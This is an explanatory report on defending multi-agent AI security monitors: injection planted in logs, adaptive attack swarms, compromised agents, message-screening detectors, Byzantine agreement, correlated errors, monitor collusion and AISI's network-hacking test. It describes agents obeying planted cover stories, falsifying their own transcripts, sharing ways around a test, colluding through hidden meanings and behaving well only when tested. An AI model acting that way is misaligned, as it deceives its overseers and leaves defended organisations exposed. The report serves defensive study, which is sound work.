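Marking logs as data is the defence that takes the least work. Pandey and Bhujang added only some tags and a sentence of instructions, which reduced the success of false authority in classification from 68% to 15%. It was much less effective against false structure in summaries. They also recommend escaping each field, which means converting special characters so that text inside the field cannot imitate its end. This protects the boundary between evidence and instructions, but lies in the evidence can still deceive a model. Cover stories fooled the models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* even though their instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data.

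Software can remove planted text from data fields before the model reads it, if it can recognise the text. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a filter based on fixed rules caught 3 of 20 injections. In Shah's tests, three filters caught at most one of 32 pieces of planted text, although they caught the same text outside a log. Timestamps and error codes apparently made the planted text look like normal system output.

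Stricter filters can also block harmless text. *VeriGrey* (2026) found that an injection detector cut an agent's success at ordinary tasks from 85.0% to 50.4% when nobody was attacking. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success from 36.7% to 5.0%. These were general tasks, but a monitoring agent that loses half its evidence is also likely to miss attacks.

Pasquini and colleagues instead propose AIOpsShield, which uses the fixed format of telemetry to remove text written by users. They report that it blocked their attacks without making the repair agents less effective. Repair agents rarely need that text, but security agents often do, because a malicious web request may be the main evidence of a break-in. The machine-parts company could run conventional detection rules on the full request and show its agent only a code number for each distinct text. The agent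 could then see that the same text appeared in six login attempts without reading it, though it would miss any clue in the wording.

Limiting an agent to a fixed set of choices prevents it from writing a misleading report or inventing a command, but it can still choose wrongly. The limit also leaves analysts without an explanation they could check.

Denying powerful tools to an agent that reads untrusted text limits the damage when other defences fail. Claude Code could not have changed the domain settings in Tenet's test without access to them. Removing a tool is also safer than telling the agent not to use it. When Shah told agents not to carry out repairs, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. Narrow permissions slow the response, however, and a read-only agent can still close a real alert or pass a false conclusion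 to an agent with more power.

Ordinary code can check some of the claims a model relies on. If a log entry describes activity as an engineer's approved repair, a program can look for the approval in the maintenance calendar and check that it covers this machine, account and hour. An intruder who faked the entry would then also have to change the calendar for the deception to work. This check works only for explanations that can be compared with an official record, so a genuine emergency repair without one might still set off an alert.

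Code can also limit which decisions the model makes. In the complete system tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if it was at least 90% confident. On three simulated networks, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25, because every attack whose alert it closed had raised another alert. On three new networks, it hid 4 of 23. In the first set of tests, the confidence limit kept four attacks from being hidden and added 2.5 false alerts a day, which seems worthwhile. However, these rules help only with attacks that the system has already detected, and it detected 17% of attacks of types its designers had not used for tuning.

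Karanjai and colleagues cut successful attacks by 90.4% by combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks, but 8.4% of attacks still worked.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of planted texts may fail once an attacker can study it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve popular defences against injection and related attacks. Adaptive attackers raised the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

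In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, went further and used a swarm to write the planted text. Eight two-agent teams each followed a different strategy, posted notes on shared boards and studied each other's best attempts. Each agent could try 20 texts, making 320 in all. The target model was carrying out an ordinary task when it received a tool's reply containing the text. The attack succeeded if the model then made a specific, unrelated tool call. The table gives the share of the 100 scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

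| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon. A defence that looks perfect against one attacker may therefore fail against a better one. The three open-weight models ranked lowest did very badly, which is a problem for defenders who follow Hugging Face's advice to have a model they can run themselves. Such a model may need much tighter limits on its tools.

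These rates don't translate directly to log monitoring. The unrelated tool calls were usually harmless, so a model's caution about dangerous actions gave it little protection. Google also switched off the separate defences that normally protect its Gemini models. The attackers saw how the target reacted to each attempt, whereas an intruder rarely sees a monitoring agent's verdict. An intruder who knows which open-weight model the company uses could practise on a private copy, but would still have to guess the monitoring agent's instructions and tools.

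Checks in ordinary code have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a program that checked each answer before delivering it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Triage is harder to protect this way, because a program can search an answer for a known secret but has no list of correct verdicts to compare with the model's. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested fixed rules for triage. Its adaptive attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks from the complete system, which is encouraging, but seven attacks are too few to be conclusive.

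### Planting text to mislead attacking agents

Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers, whose agents must read replies from the machines they attack. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presents Mantis, a system that runs decoy services whose replies contain text meant for attacking agents. Mantis can use this text to lead an agent away from its goal or to try to make it attack its operator's machine. In the paper's experiments, Mantis was effective against more than 95% of automated attacks. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes a test of a similar idea on GPT-4o. The idea was inspired by malware that contains sequences designed to crash the tools analysts use to study it.

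Both studies used models that are now old, but Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that the tactic could still work against some current attackers, because DeepSeek's Flash models are common on ARTEX installations and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted almost nothing. Defenders, like intruders, can rehearse on a downloaded copy of the model. But making an agent take one harmless step is much easier than stopping an attack, and an attacker who uses a stronger model will be harder to mislead.

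Attackers can also protect their agents with defenders' methods, such as marking replies as untrusted data or checking results with ordinary code. A person supervising the attack may notice the planted text and recognise the decoy. In a swarm, one agent's failure can warn the others, as happened on the OpenAI agents' message board. But a false finding in a shared store like ARTEX's graph could mislead every agent that reads it.

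Planted text can also harm the wrong people. A company's own agents may read it while searching for flaws, so the company should plant it where they are instructed not to look. Text that tries to damage the attacker's machine is riskier, because the attacker's agents may be running on another victim's hacked servers, as in the credential thefts Google described in September. Sending an agent after a worthless password wastes the attacker's time without endangering that victim's systems.

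## Stopping a compromised agent from misleading the others

Suppose an attacker plants a note in the machine-parts company's web logs, claiming that the maintenance account's strange logins are part of an approved repair. The agent that reads the logs accepts the note and tells the coordinator, in its own words, that the logins are harmless. The coordinator never sees the planted text, only an ordinary report from a teammate, which a filter for suspicious text would not flag.

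An agent can follow its instructions and still mislead the others if it works from false evidence. An intruder can also capture an agent by taking over its machine or stealing its credentials, and then choose what it reports. The other agents have trouble recognising either problem. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that an agent cannot tell from the messages it receives which of the other agents to trust.

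### How the damage spreads

A false claim can spread quickly through messages and persist in shared memory. If the log-reading agent writes "maintenance logins approved this week" in the team's notes, an agent that starts work tomorrow will read it, even if somebody has shut down the first agent. A later summary of the notes may also leave out where the claim came from.

A compromised agent can mislead the others through shared tools, without sending them a message. For example, it could change the team's search script to skip records from the web server. The other agents would then miss any evidence in those records, even if they ran the search correctly.

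Delegation can let an agent with few permissions use those of an agent with more. The log-reading agent may have no right to change the firewall, but it can ask the agent that does. If the firewall agent checks only that the request came from a team member, an intruder can get the firewall opened by planting text in the logs. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, describes a similar attack. Outside content passes through several trusted agents, with each handover looking valid on its own, until it reaches one that can run code or send email.

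Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Code*, put malicious instructions into agents in three software-writing systems running on GPT-4o-mini. Users asked for harmless programs, but with the most effective choice of compromised agents, the systems delivered working malicious software 45–84% of the time. Compromised coding and testing agents were more dangerous than compromised design agents. In a team that writes and tests security patches, a compromised testing agent could approve a patch containing a backdoor. Adding a safety warning to the user's request barely helped in the system where attacks had worked 84% of the time.

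### How strong the evidence is

Yang and colleagues sort the failures into seven classes. For each class, the table gives an example and the number of studies the review lists for the attack path that leads most directly to that class. The counts include only studies that had passed peer review or received at least ten citations.

| Failure | Example at the machine-parts company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
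| Compromise escapes one agent | A false note spreads through shared memory | 11 studies |
| Loss of independence | Two reviewers secretly coordinate, or rely on the same false source | 13 studies, shared with the next row |
| Corrupted group decision | A captured agent swings a vote on isolating the file server | 13 studies, shared with the row above |
| Redirected goal | The team gradually abandons its investigation | Sparse, mostly from related work |
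| Leak between agents | A password reaches an agent that should not have it | 11 studies |
| Misuse of delegated authority | A log reader gets the firewall agent to open a connection | 10 studies |
| Blocked or exhausted team | One agent ties up the shared search system | Sparse, with one direct study |

These counts reflect how much attention each failure has received, not how often it happens in working systems. Of the 44 evaluations in the review, 21 examined attacks that could also affect a single agent. Only six of those compared the team with a single agent, so the other 15 do not show whether having several agents made matters worse. The team's membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, so there is little evidence about swarms that add agents during an incident.

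Checking every message for lies would not prevent all these failures. The review describes research in which a group reached a false conclusion from reports that were each true. A captured agent might cause the same error by reporting only the facts that make an intrusion look harmless.

### SAIGuard: testing a message before delivery

Some defences examine how messages affect the team as a whole. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presented a system that estimates a message's effect before delivering it. In an earlier small trial with six agents, an attack changed the numerical description of any one agent by at most 3%, but that of the whole team by about 52%.

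SAIGuard works in five steps:

1. It draws the team as a network whose links show which agents can message each other. A model turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a list of numbers.
2. When a message arrives, SAIGuard converts it into numbers too and adds them to the recipient's description.
3. A small neural network passes information between linked agents to approximate the next rounds of conversation, without running the agents themselves.
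4. Another network, trained only on attack-free conversations, tries to reconstruct the result. It makes small errors on familiar patterns and larger ones on unusual patterns.
5. If the error for any agent or for the whole team is too large, SAIGuard steps in. It blocks a malicious message from outside, or asks the sender to write a new message if someone altered the original on the way.

The limit for "too large" is

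*τ* = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

Here *m* is the median error in attack-free conversations, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from *m*. If *m* were 2.0 and the MAD 0.1, SAIGuard would flag errors above about 2.44.

The main tests used teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents, three of them under attack. The researchers compared SAIGuard with six other defences, of which XG-Guard did best. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four ways of linking the agents.

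| Attack | Task | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | School mathematics | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Malicious tool results | Requests that need software tools | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | Questions answered from stored documents | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages | Multiple-choice questions | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

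About four fifths of SAIGuard's average advantage over XG-Guard comes from the poisoned-memory test. SAIGuard also did well with other models and with teams of up to 80 agents.

Under attack, the teams' average accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 80.1% with XG-Guard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. Shi and colleagues give no accuracy for teams that were not under attack, so it is unknown whether SAIGuard reduces accuracy in normal use. SAIGuard also benefited in the experiment from replacing the malicious instructions it detected in an agent with benign ones, but a company facing a new attack may have no clean version to substitute.

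In the poisoned-memory test, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the malicious messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious. If three eighths of the messages were malicious, matching the share of agents under attack, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, a real team where one message in a thousand is malicious would get about ten false alarms for every malicious message caught.

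### OpenEvoShield: adapting to new attacks

A detector that has learned what normal conversation looks like becomes outdated when attackers change tactics or the company gives its agents new tools. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tries to track each change at a different speed.

In each round of conversation, OpenEvoShield first measures whether the messages are moving towards known attacks and whether they differ from recent normal traffic. These measurements set two learning rates, with the rate for attacks normally ten times the rate for normal behaviour. The system then updates its average picture of normal behaviour, μ, using the latest conversation, *z*:

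μ_new = (1 − α) μ_old + α*z*

A small α keeps an attacker from quickly teaching the system that malicious behaviour is normal. Next, three classifiers learn from the latest attacks, with a penalty for changing settings that were important for recognising earlier ones. Finally, the system looks for anomalies in single agents, small groups and the whole team. It labels any attack "unknown" that resembles none of the types it has learned.

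The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite, an old, small model. Attacks and normal behaviour stayed stable for the first 30 rounds. Over the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour shifted. The last 30 rounds used entirely new kinds of attack. The tasks included common-sense questions, tool use and questions answered from stored documents. The table compares results from the last 30 rounds for OpenEvoShield, INFA-GUARD (the strongest fixed defence) and a version of INFA-GUARD that kept learning.

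| Defence | Planted instructions succeeded | Tool attacks succeeded | Memory attacks succeeded | New attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 45.5% | 63.2% | 0% |
| INFA-GUARD, fixed | 62.5% | 35.8% | 42.3% | 3.1% |
| INFA-GUARD, still learning | 40.5% | 20.8% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenEvoShield | 28.5% | 8.5% | 13.0% | 61.8% |

The main weakness of this test is that OpenEvoShield learned from correct labels of which agents were malicious. A security team has no such labels during an intrusion, and it would record an undetected attack as normal behaviour. OpenEvoShield also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless agents in the last stage, or about two in a team of 45. Zhang and colleagues report how often the defence succeeded but not the team's accuracy on its tasks, so they do not show how much useful work the team would lose to these mistakes.

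Both systems were tested on tasks far from real security work. Their agents mostly answered questions with known answers, while investigators must reach a verdict from incomplete records. The tool-use tests come closest, because a deceived agent could take a harmful action. Neither study had a swarm investigate an intrusion or let an attacker study the detector and try again.

Security agents also send unusual messages for good reasons. An agent that finds an intruder's command may need to quote it to the others, and the whole team will exchange more messages than normal during an emergency. A detector trained on days without attacks could block a warning the team needs. A company could test for this by replaying recorded intrusions through the detector before letting it block messages.

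### Agreement when some members may lie

A group member with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, such as by staying silent, lying, or telling different members different things. Without signed messages, a group can guarantee agreement despite *f* such members only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members in all, so fewer than a third may be faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) attributes this one-third limit to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and colleagues.

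A group of three agents cannot reliably agree on what to do if one of them is lying. Suppose the coordinator tells the web agent to isolate the file server, but the file agent reports that the coordinator told it to wait. The web agent cannot tell whether the coordinator gave two different orders or the file agent is lying. The coordinator may be honest, so the web agent must obey and isolate the server. But if the coordinator is the liar and did tell the file agent to wait, the file agent must obey its order for the same reason, and the two honest agents do opposite things. With a fourth agent, the honest members can compare the orders they received and follow the majority, so a single liar can no longer make them act differently.

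A group with three faulty members needs at least ten members to guarantee agreement by exchanging unsigned messages. SAIGuard's tests had eight agents with three under attack, so such an exchange could not have guaranteed agreement among the other five. This does not invalidate the results, because SAIGuard filters messages rather than running an agreement procedure. But a company with such a team could not count on an agreement procedure if the filter failed.

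The classical result only partly applies to language models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that it assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, while a compromise can spread from agent to agent. A team of ten that can tolerate three compromised agents loses its guarantee when a fourth is compromised. Honest agents may also give different answers to the same question, so disagreement does not prove that any agent is faulty.

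Language models sometimes do better than the limit suggests. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports that teams solving school mathematics problems kept their consensus when up to six of their seven members were malicious. The theorem still holds, because it concerns guarantees against the worst possible behaviour. An honest agent can probably resist the others in these problems by checking the arithmetic itself, but an agent monitoring software cannot use calculation to check whether an engineer made an emergency repair.

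In the tests in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups with Byzantine members failed mainly by never reaching a decision rather than by settling on an invalid one. A defending team therefore needs a default action for when its members cannot agree, as it does for when a person does not answer.

Agents that are guaranteed to agree can still reach the wrong verdict. If ten agents read the same false note about an approved repair, they can all follow the procedure and agree to close the alert. The classical rules require this outcome, because if every honest member starts with the same answer, the group must keep it.

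### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose five agents review an alert, each misses 10% of real attacks, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three miss the same attack is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If all five reviewers always miss the same attacks, the vote misses 10% of attacks, the same as one reviewer would alone. The middle row of the table assumes that 4% of attacks fool all five reviewers and that the reviewers make their other mistakes independently.

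| Relation between the mistakes | Majority misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 4% of attacks fool everyone | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Always the same | 10% | 10% |

In the middle case, adding more reviewers of the same kind could never reduce the share of attacks missed below 4%, because that 4% would fool the new reviewers too.

Captured reviewers weaken a vote even faster. If one of five independent reviewers always votes "harmless", the majority misses 5.2% of attacks, because mistakes by two of the other four are enough to let an attack through. With two captured reviewers, the majority misses 27%, and with three it misses everything the intruder wants to hide.

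### Whether mixing models helps

Researchers measure shared mistakes with a correlation that is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The middle row of the table above corresponds to about 0.38. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that *k* such judges are worth is

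*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

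Average correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.1% predicted from their correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but a smaller test with programming tasks showed the same pattern.

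Using models from different developers only modestly lowers the correlation between their errors. Chen measured a correlation of 0.46 between model families and 0.53 within them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.38 and 0.40 on a harder set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlation between models from the same developer, and between models that were individually more accurate. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes a team makes but increase the share that its models have in common.

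Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. In one test on 15 open-weight models, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For two reviewers that each miss 10% of attacks, using different families instead of the same one would cut joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the reviewer from the other family missed 14%, joint misses would be 4.1%, and nearly all the benefit would disappear. In the tests, pairing different families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' internal signals, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another.

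A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the correct answer. Chen found that on the harder questions, a vote among three models of unequal quality was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. Among models of similar quality, however, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

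None of these studies used security alerts, so their figures may not carry over. Mixing models still seems worthwhile if they are about equally good, but a company should not count five models as five independent opinions. It would probably gain more by giving the reviewers different evidence. A planted web request cannot directly deceive a reviewer that reads only the server's sensor records. A human reviewer may also add more independence than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, while the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

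The team can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving each model a claim and its opposite, such as "an engineer made this login" and "no engineer made this login". If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The check misses models whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other, such as an agent that believes a cover story.

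### Signed messages and separate credentials

A digital signature shows which key signed a message and reveals any later change to it. If the coordinator in the example with three agents had signed its orders, the other two agents could have compared them and seen that it told one to isolate the server and the other to wait. If nobody can forge a signature and messages arrive on time, a group can reach agreement with fewer than 3*f* + 1 members.

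Each agent needs its own key for signing messages, and a separate program should hold that key, as with passwords. The signature should cover the recipient, the task and a running number as well as the text. Otherwise an intruder could record a genuine order to reopen the firewall and send it again a week later. Recipients also have to check the signatures, which at least one agent in the July swarm failed to do.

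A signed message can still be false. The log-reading agent that accepted the false repair note would sign its mistaken report like any other. Each message should therefore also identify the records behind each claim, so that the coordinator can have another agent read them. These references are easily lost when agents summarise each other's work. Yang and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to keep track of a request's origin and purpose through such rewriting.

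Giving each agent its own credentials lets the company cut off a captured agent without stopping the whole team. These credentials work best if they expire quickly and cover only one task. When the log-reading agent asks for a firewall change, the program that controls the firewall should check whether the original task allows the change, not just whether the firewall agent has permission to make it. The review describes proposals that attach the user's original purpose to each permission as agents pass it on. It also describes Maris, a system that checks messages and tool use against fixed policies, but such a system protects only the traffic that passes through it.

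### Records that agents cannot alter

The agents in the July attack falsified some of their own transcripts, so a defending team needs records that its members cannot rewrite. The simplest arrangement is a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not let agents change or delete old ones. The program that carries out an agent's commands should write the entries, because an agent that reports its own actions can leave some out.

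A chain of digital fingerprints makes later changes visible. The recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

H is a function whose output changes completely if any part of its input changes. If an intruder alters entry 50, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one will no longer match. An intruder who controls the recorder could recalculate the whole chain, so the recorder should regularly send its latest fingerprint to a machine run by someone else. An investigator can then compare that copy with the recorder's fingerprint for the same entry.

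The chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the recorder stored it, not that the entry was true. Permanent records can also contain passwords and personal information that the company would rather delete, so the company should remove these before storage or encrypt them with a key it can destroy.

### Replacing a suspect agent

When an agent behaves suspiciously, the company can suspend it, cancel its credentials and start a replacement from a clean copy. The replacement should not inherit the old agent's memory, which may contain the text that caused the problem. It also should not just read the same log with the same model, because it may well make the same mistake. Another model or a person could check the disputed evidence first.

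Removing the compromised agent does not undo its effects. Its false note may have led three other agents to close alerts, and one of those agents may have created subagents that repeated the claim. Somebody has to find everything that depended on the note, reopen the alerts and reverse any permission changes. This is possible only if the team recorded which evidence each agent used. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test this kind of recovery much less than prevention and containment.

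An intruder could also exploit the replacement process by making healthy agents look suspicious, so that the company shuts down its own defence during an attack. A safer first step is to remove a suspected agent's power to act and stop counting its votes, while still letting it send reports marked as untrusted. The company can also limit how many agents it replaces at once and keep a simple rule-based monitor running throughout.

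### When monitors collude

Monitors collude when they work together to hide something they should report. An intruder who has captured several monitors could direct them to collude, but agents might also cooperate on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they shared ways around their test. The review cites experiments in which agents coordinated through hidden meanings in harmless-looking messages. These experiments show that collusion is possible, but not how likely it is among deployed security monitors.

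Collusion is hard to prove because two monitors that run on the same model may both clear an intruder by mistake. The response to collusion and to shared mistakes is similar. Each monitor should record its verdict before it sees any others, and choose from a few fixed answers to leave less room for hidden messages. Monitors still have to cite evidence, but the company can store it separately until all of them have voted.

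Choosing reviewers at random makes it harder for a small group to control the review of an alert. If two of ten monitors are colluding and each alert goes to two monitors, a random draw will pick both colluders for an average of one alert in 45. A fixed assignment could put them together every time. Random choice offers no protection if all ten monitors run on the same model and that model tends to cooperate with its copies.

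The company can also slip simulated attacks into the alerts and see which monitors dismiss them. A capable model may recognise a test and behave well only for that case, so the tests should closely resemble real incidents. People should recheck a random sample of closed alerts, using the original telemetry rather than the monitors' summaries.

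## Whether defenders can match attackers in cost, speed and access to models

Defenders pay for a second reviewer or a simulated attack even on days when nobody attacks, while attackers pay only for their attempts. Attackers also need just one way in and can choose a weekend to use it. A defender like the machine-parts company has advantages too, because it knows its network, can change it overnight and can plant false passwords in it. When a software maker repairs a flaw, the repair protects every customer who installs it.

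### Arguments for each side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It lists 44 ways AI might change the balance and finds no single answer, because AI will help some parts of attack and defence and hinder others.

David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal because the exploit either works or doesn't. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and its mistakes can take down the systems it protects, so a person has to weigh each action. The argument applies better to responding to intrusions than to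 finding flaws. A defending agent that reproduces a flaw on a copy of a program gets the same clear signal as an attacker and can't break anything that customers use.

Balassone and colleagues found that attackers and defenders did almost equally well in their small contests when defenders had to keep services running, and they take this as evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers.

In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Rebecca Slayton attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to badly managed defences. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, a cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and probably cost the attackers more than the defenders. Stealing files is much easier than sabotaging machinery, but Slayton's point about bad management fits the recent cases, in which agents often got in with old keys and reused passwords.

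### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

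*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The third column of the table gives the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column gives the result from a version of the model in which the defender repairs only half the flaws it finds.

| Flaws found by each side | Share the defender missed | Zero-days for the attacker | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
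|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 5 |

Extra effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and helps the defender later, once the defender has found nearly everything. Better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so in this model AI would favour attackers for a while and defenders eventually. But the last column never turns in the defender's favour. Given the repair bottleneck, defenders may need faster repairs more than better searches.

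The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other side finds. New code makes the defender's task harder by adding flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they may when both use similar AI models.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) reply that this reasoning leaves out organisations that barely invest in defence. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Neglecting security may have been a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes each extra attack cheaper and so exposes these organisations to many more attacks. They expect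 most of these organisations to invest only after suffering serious damage.

### How layers of defence hold up

An attacker with thousands of agents can try thousands of different approaches. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers of defence would stop them. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets through is

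*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*

With ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attacks succeeds is 0.1%. If the number of attacks grew a millionfold, 27 such layers would keep the chance that low. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset exponential growth in attacks.

Seventeen extra layers is a lot for a real company, however, and real layers don't fail independently. A stolen administrator password may get an intruder past several at once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding a shortcut past every layer, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting in within 100 attempts, however many layers the company added.

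Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so once they break a layer, it stays broken until the defender repairs it. Suppose there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts and repairs everything each time. The chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers gets through unnoticed is then below 5%. If the defender noticed only 1% of attempts, about 5,700 of the attackers would get through.

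Speed matters in a similar way. If defenders detect intruders at a rate of *λ* per hour and each layer takes *τ* hours to break, an attack gets through *n* layers unnoticed with probability

e^(−*λτn*)

If both sides double their speed, this probability stays the same, though attackers can make more attempts in the same time. If only the attackers double their speed, with ten layers and *λτ* starting at 1, the probability rises from 0.0045% to 0.67%, almost 150 times as high. Lohn points out that defenders can slow attackers down, for example by limiting file transfers or requiring approval for risky actions.

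### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how well current models break into a network without human help. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

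*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Its Windows accounts and machines are divided into three separately managed groups, for the main business, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines.

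The models began on an attacking machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's Windows accounts. AISI told them to gain control of the research group by recovering the scrambled form of its main administrator's password, and gave them no other guidance. The models formed theories about the protected services, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools.

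| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

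The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have broken into those machines.

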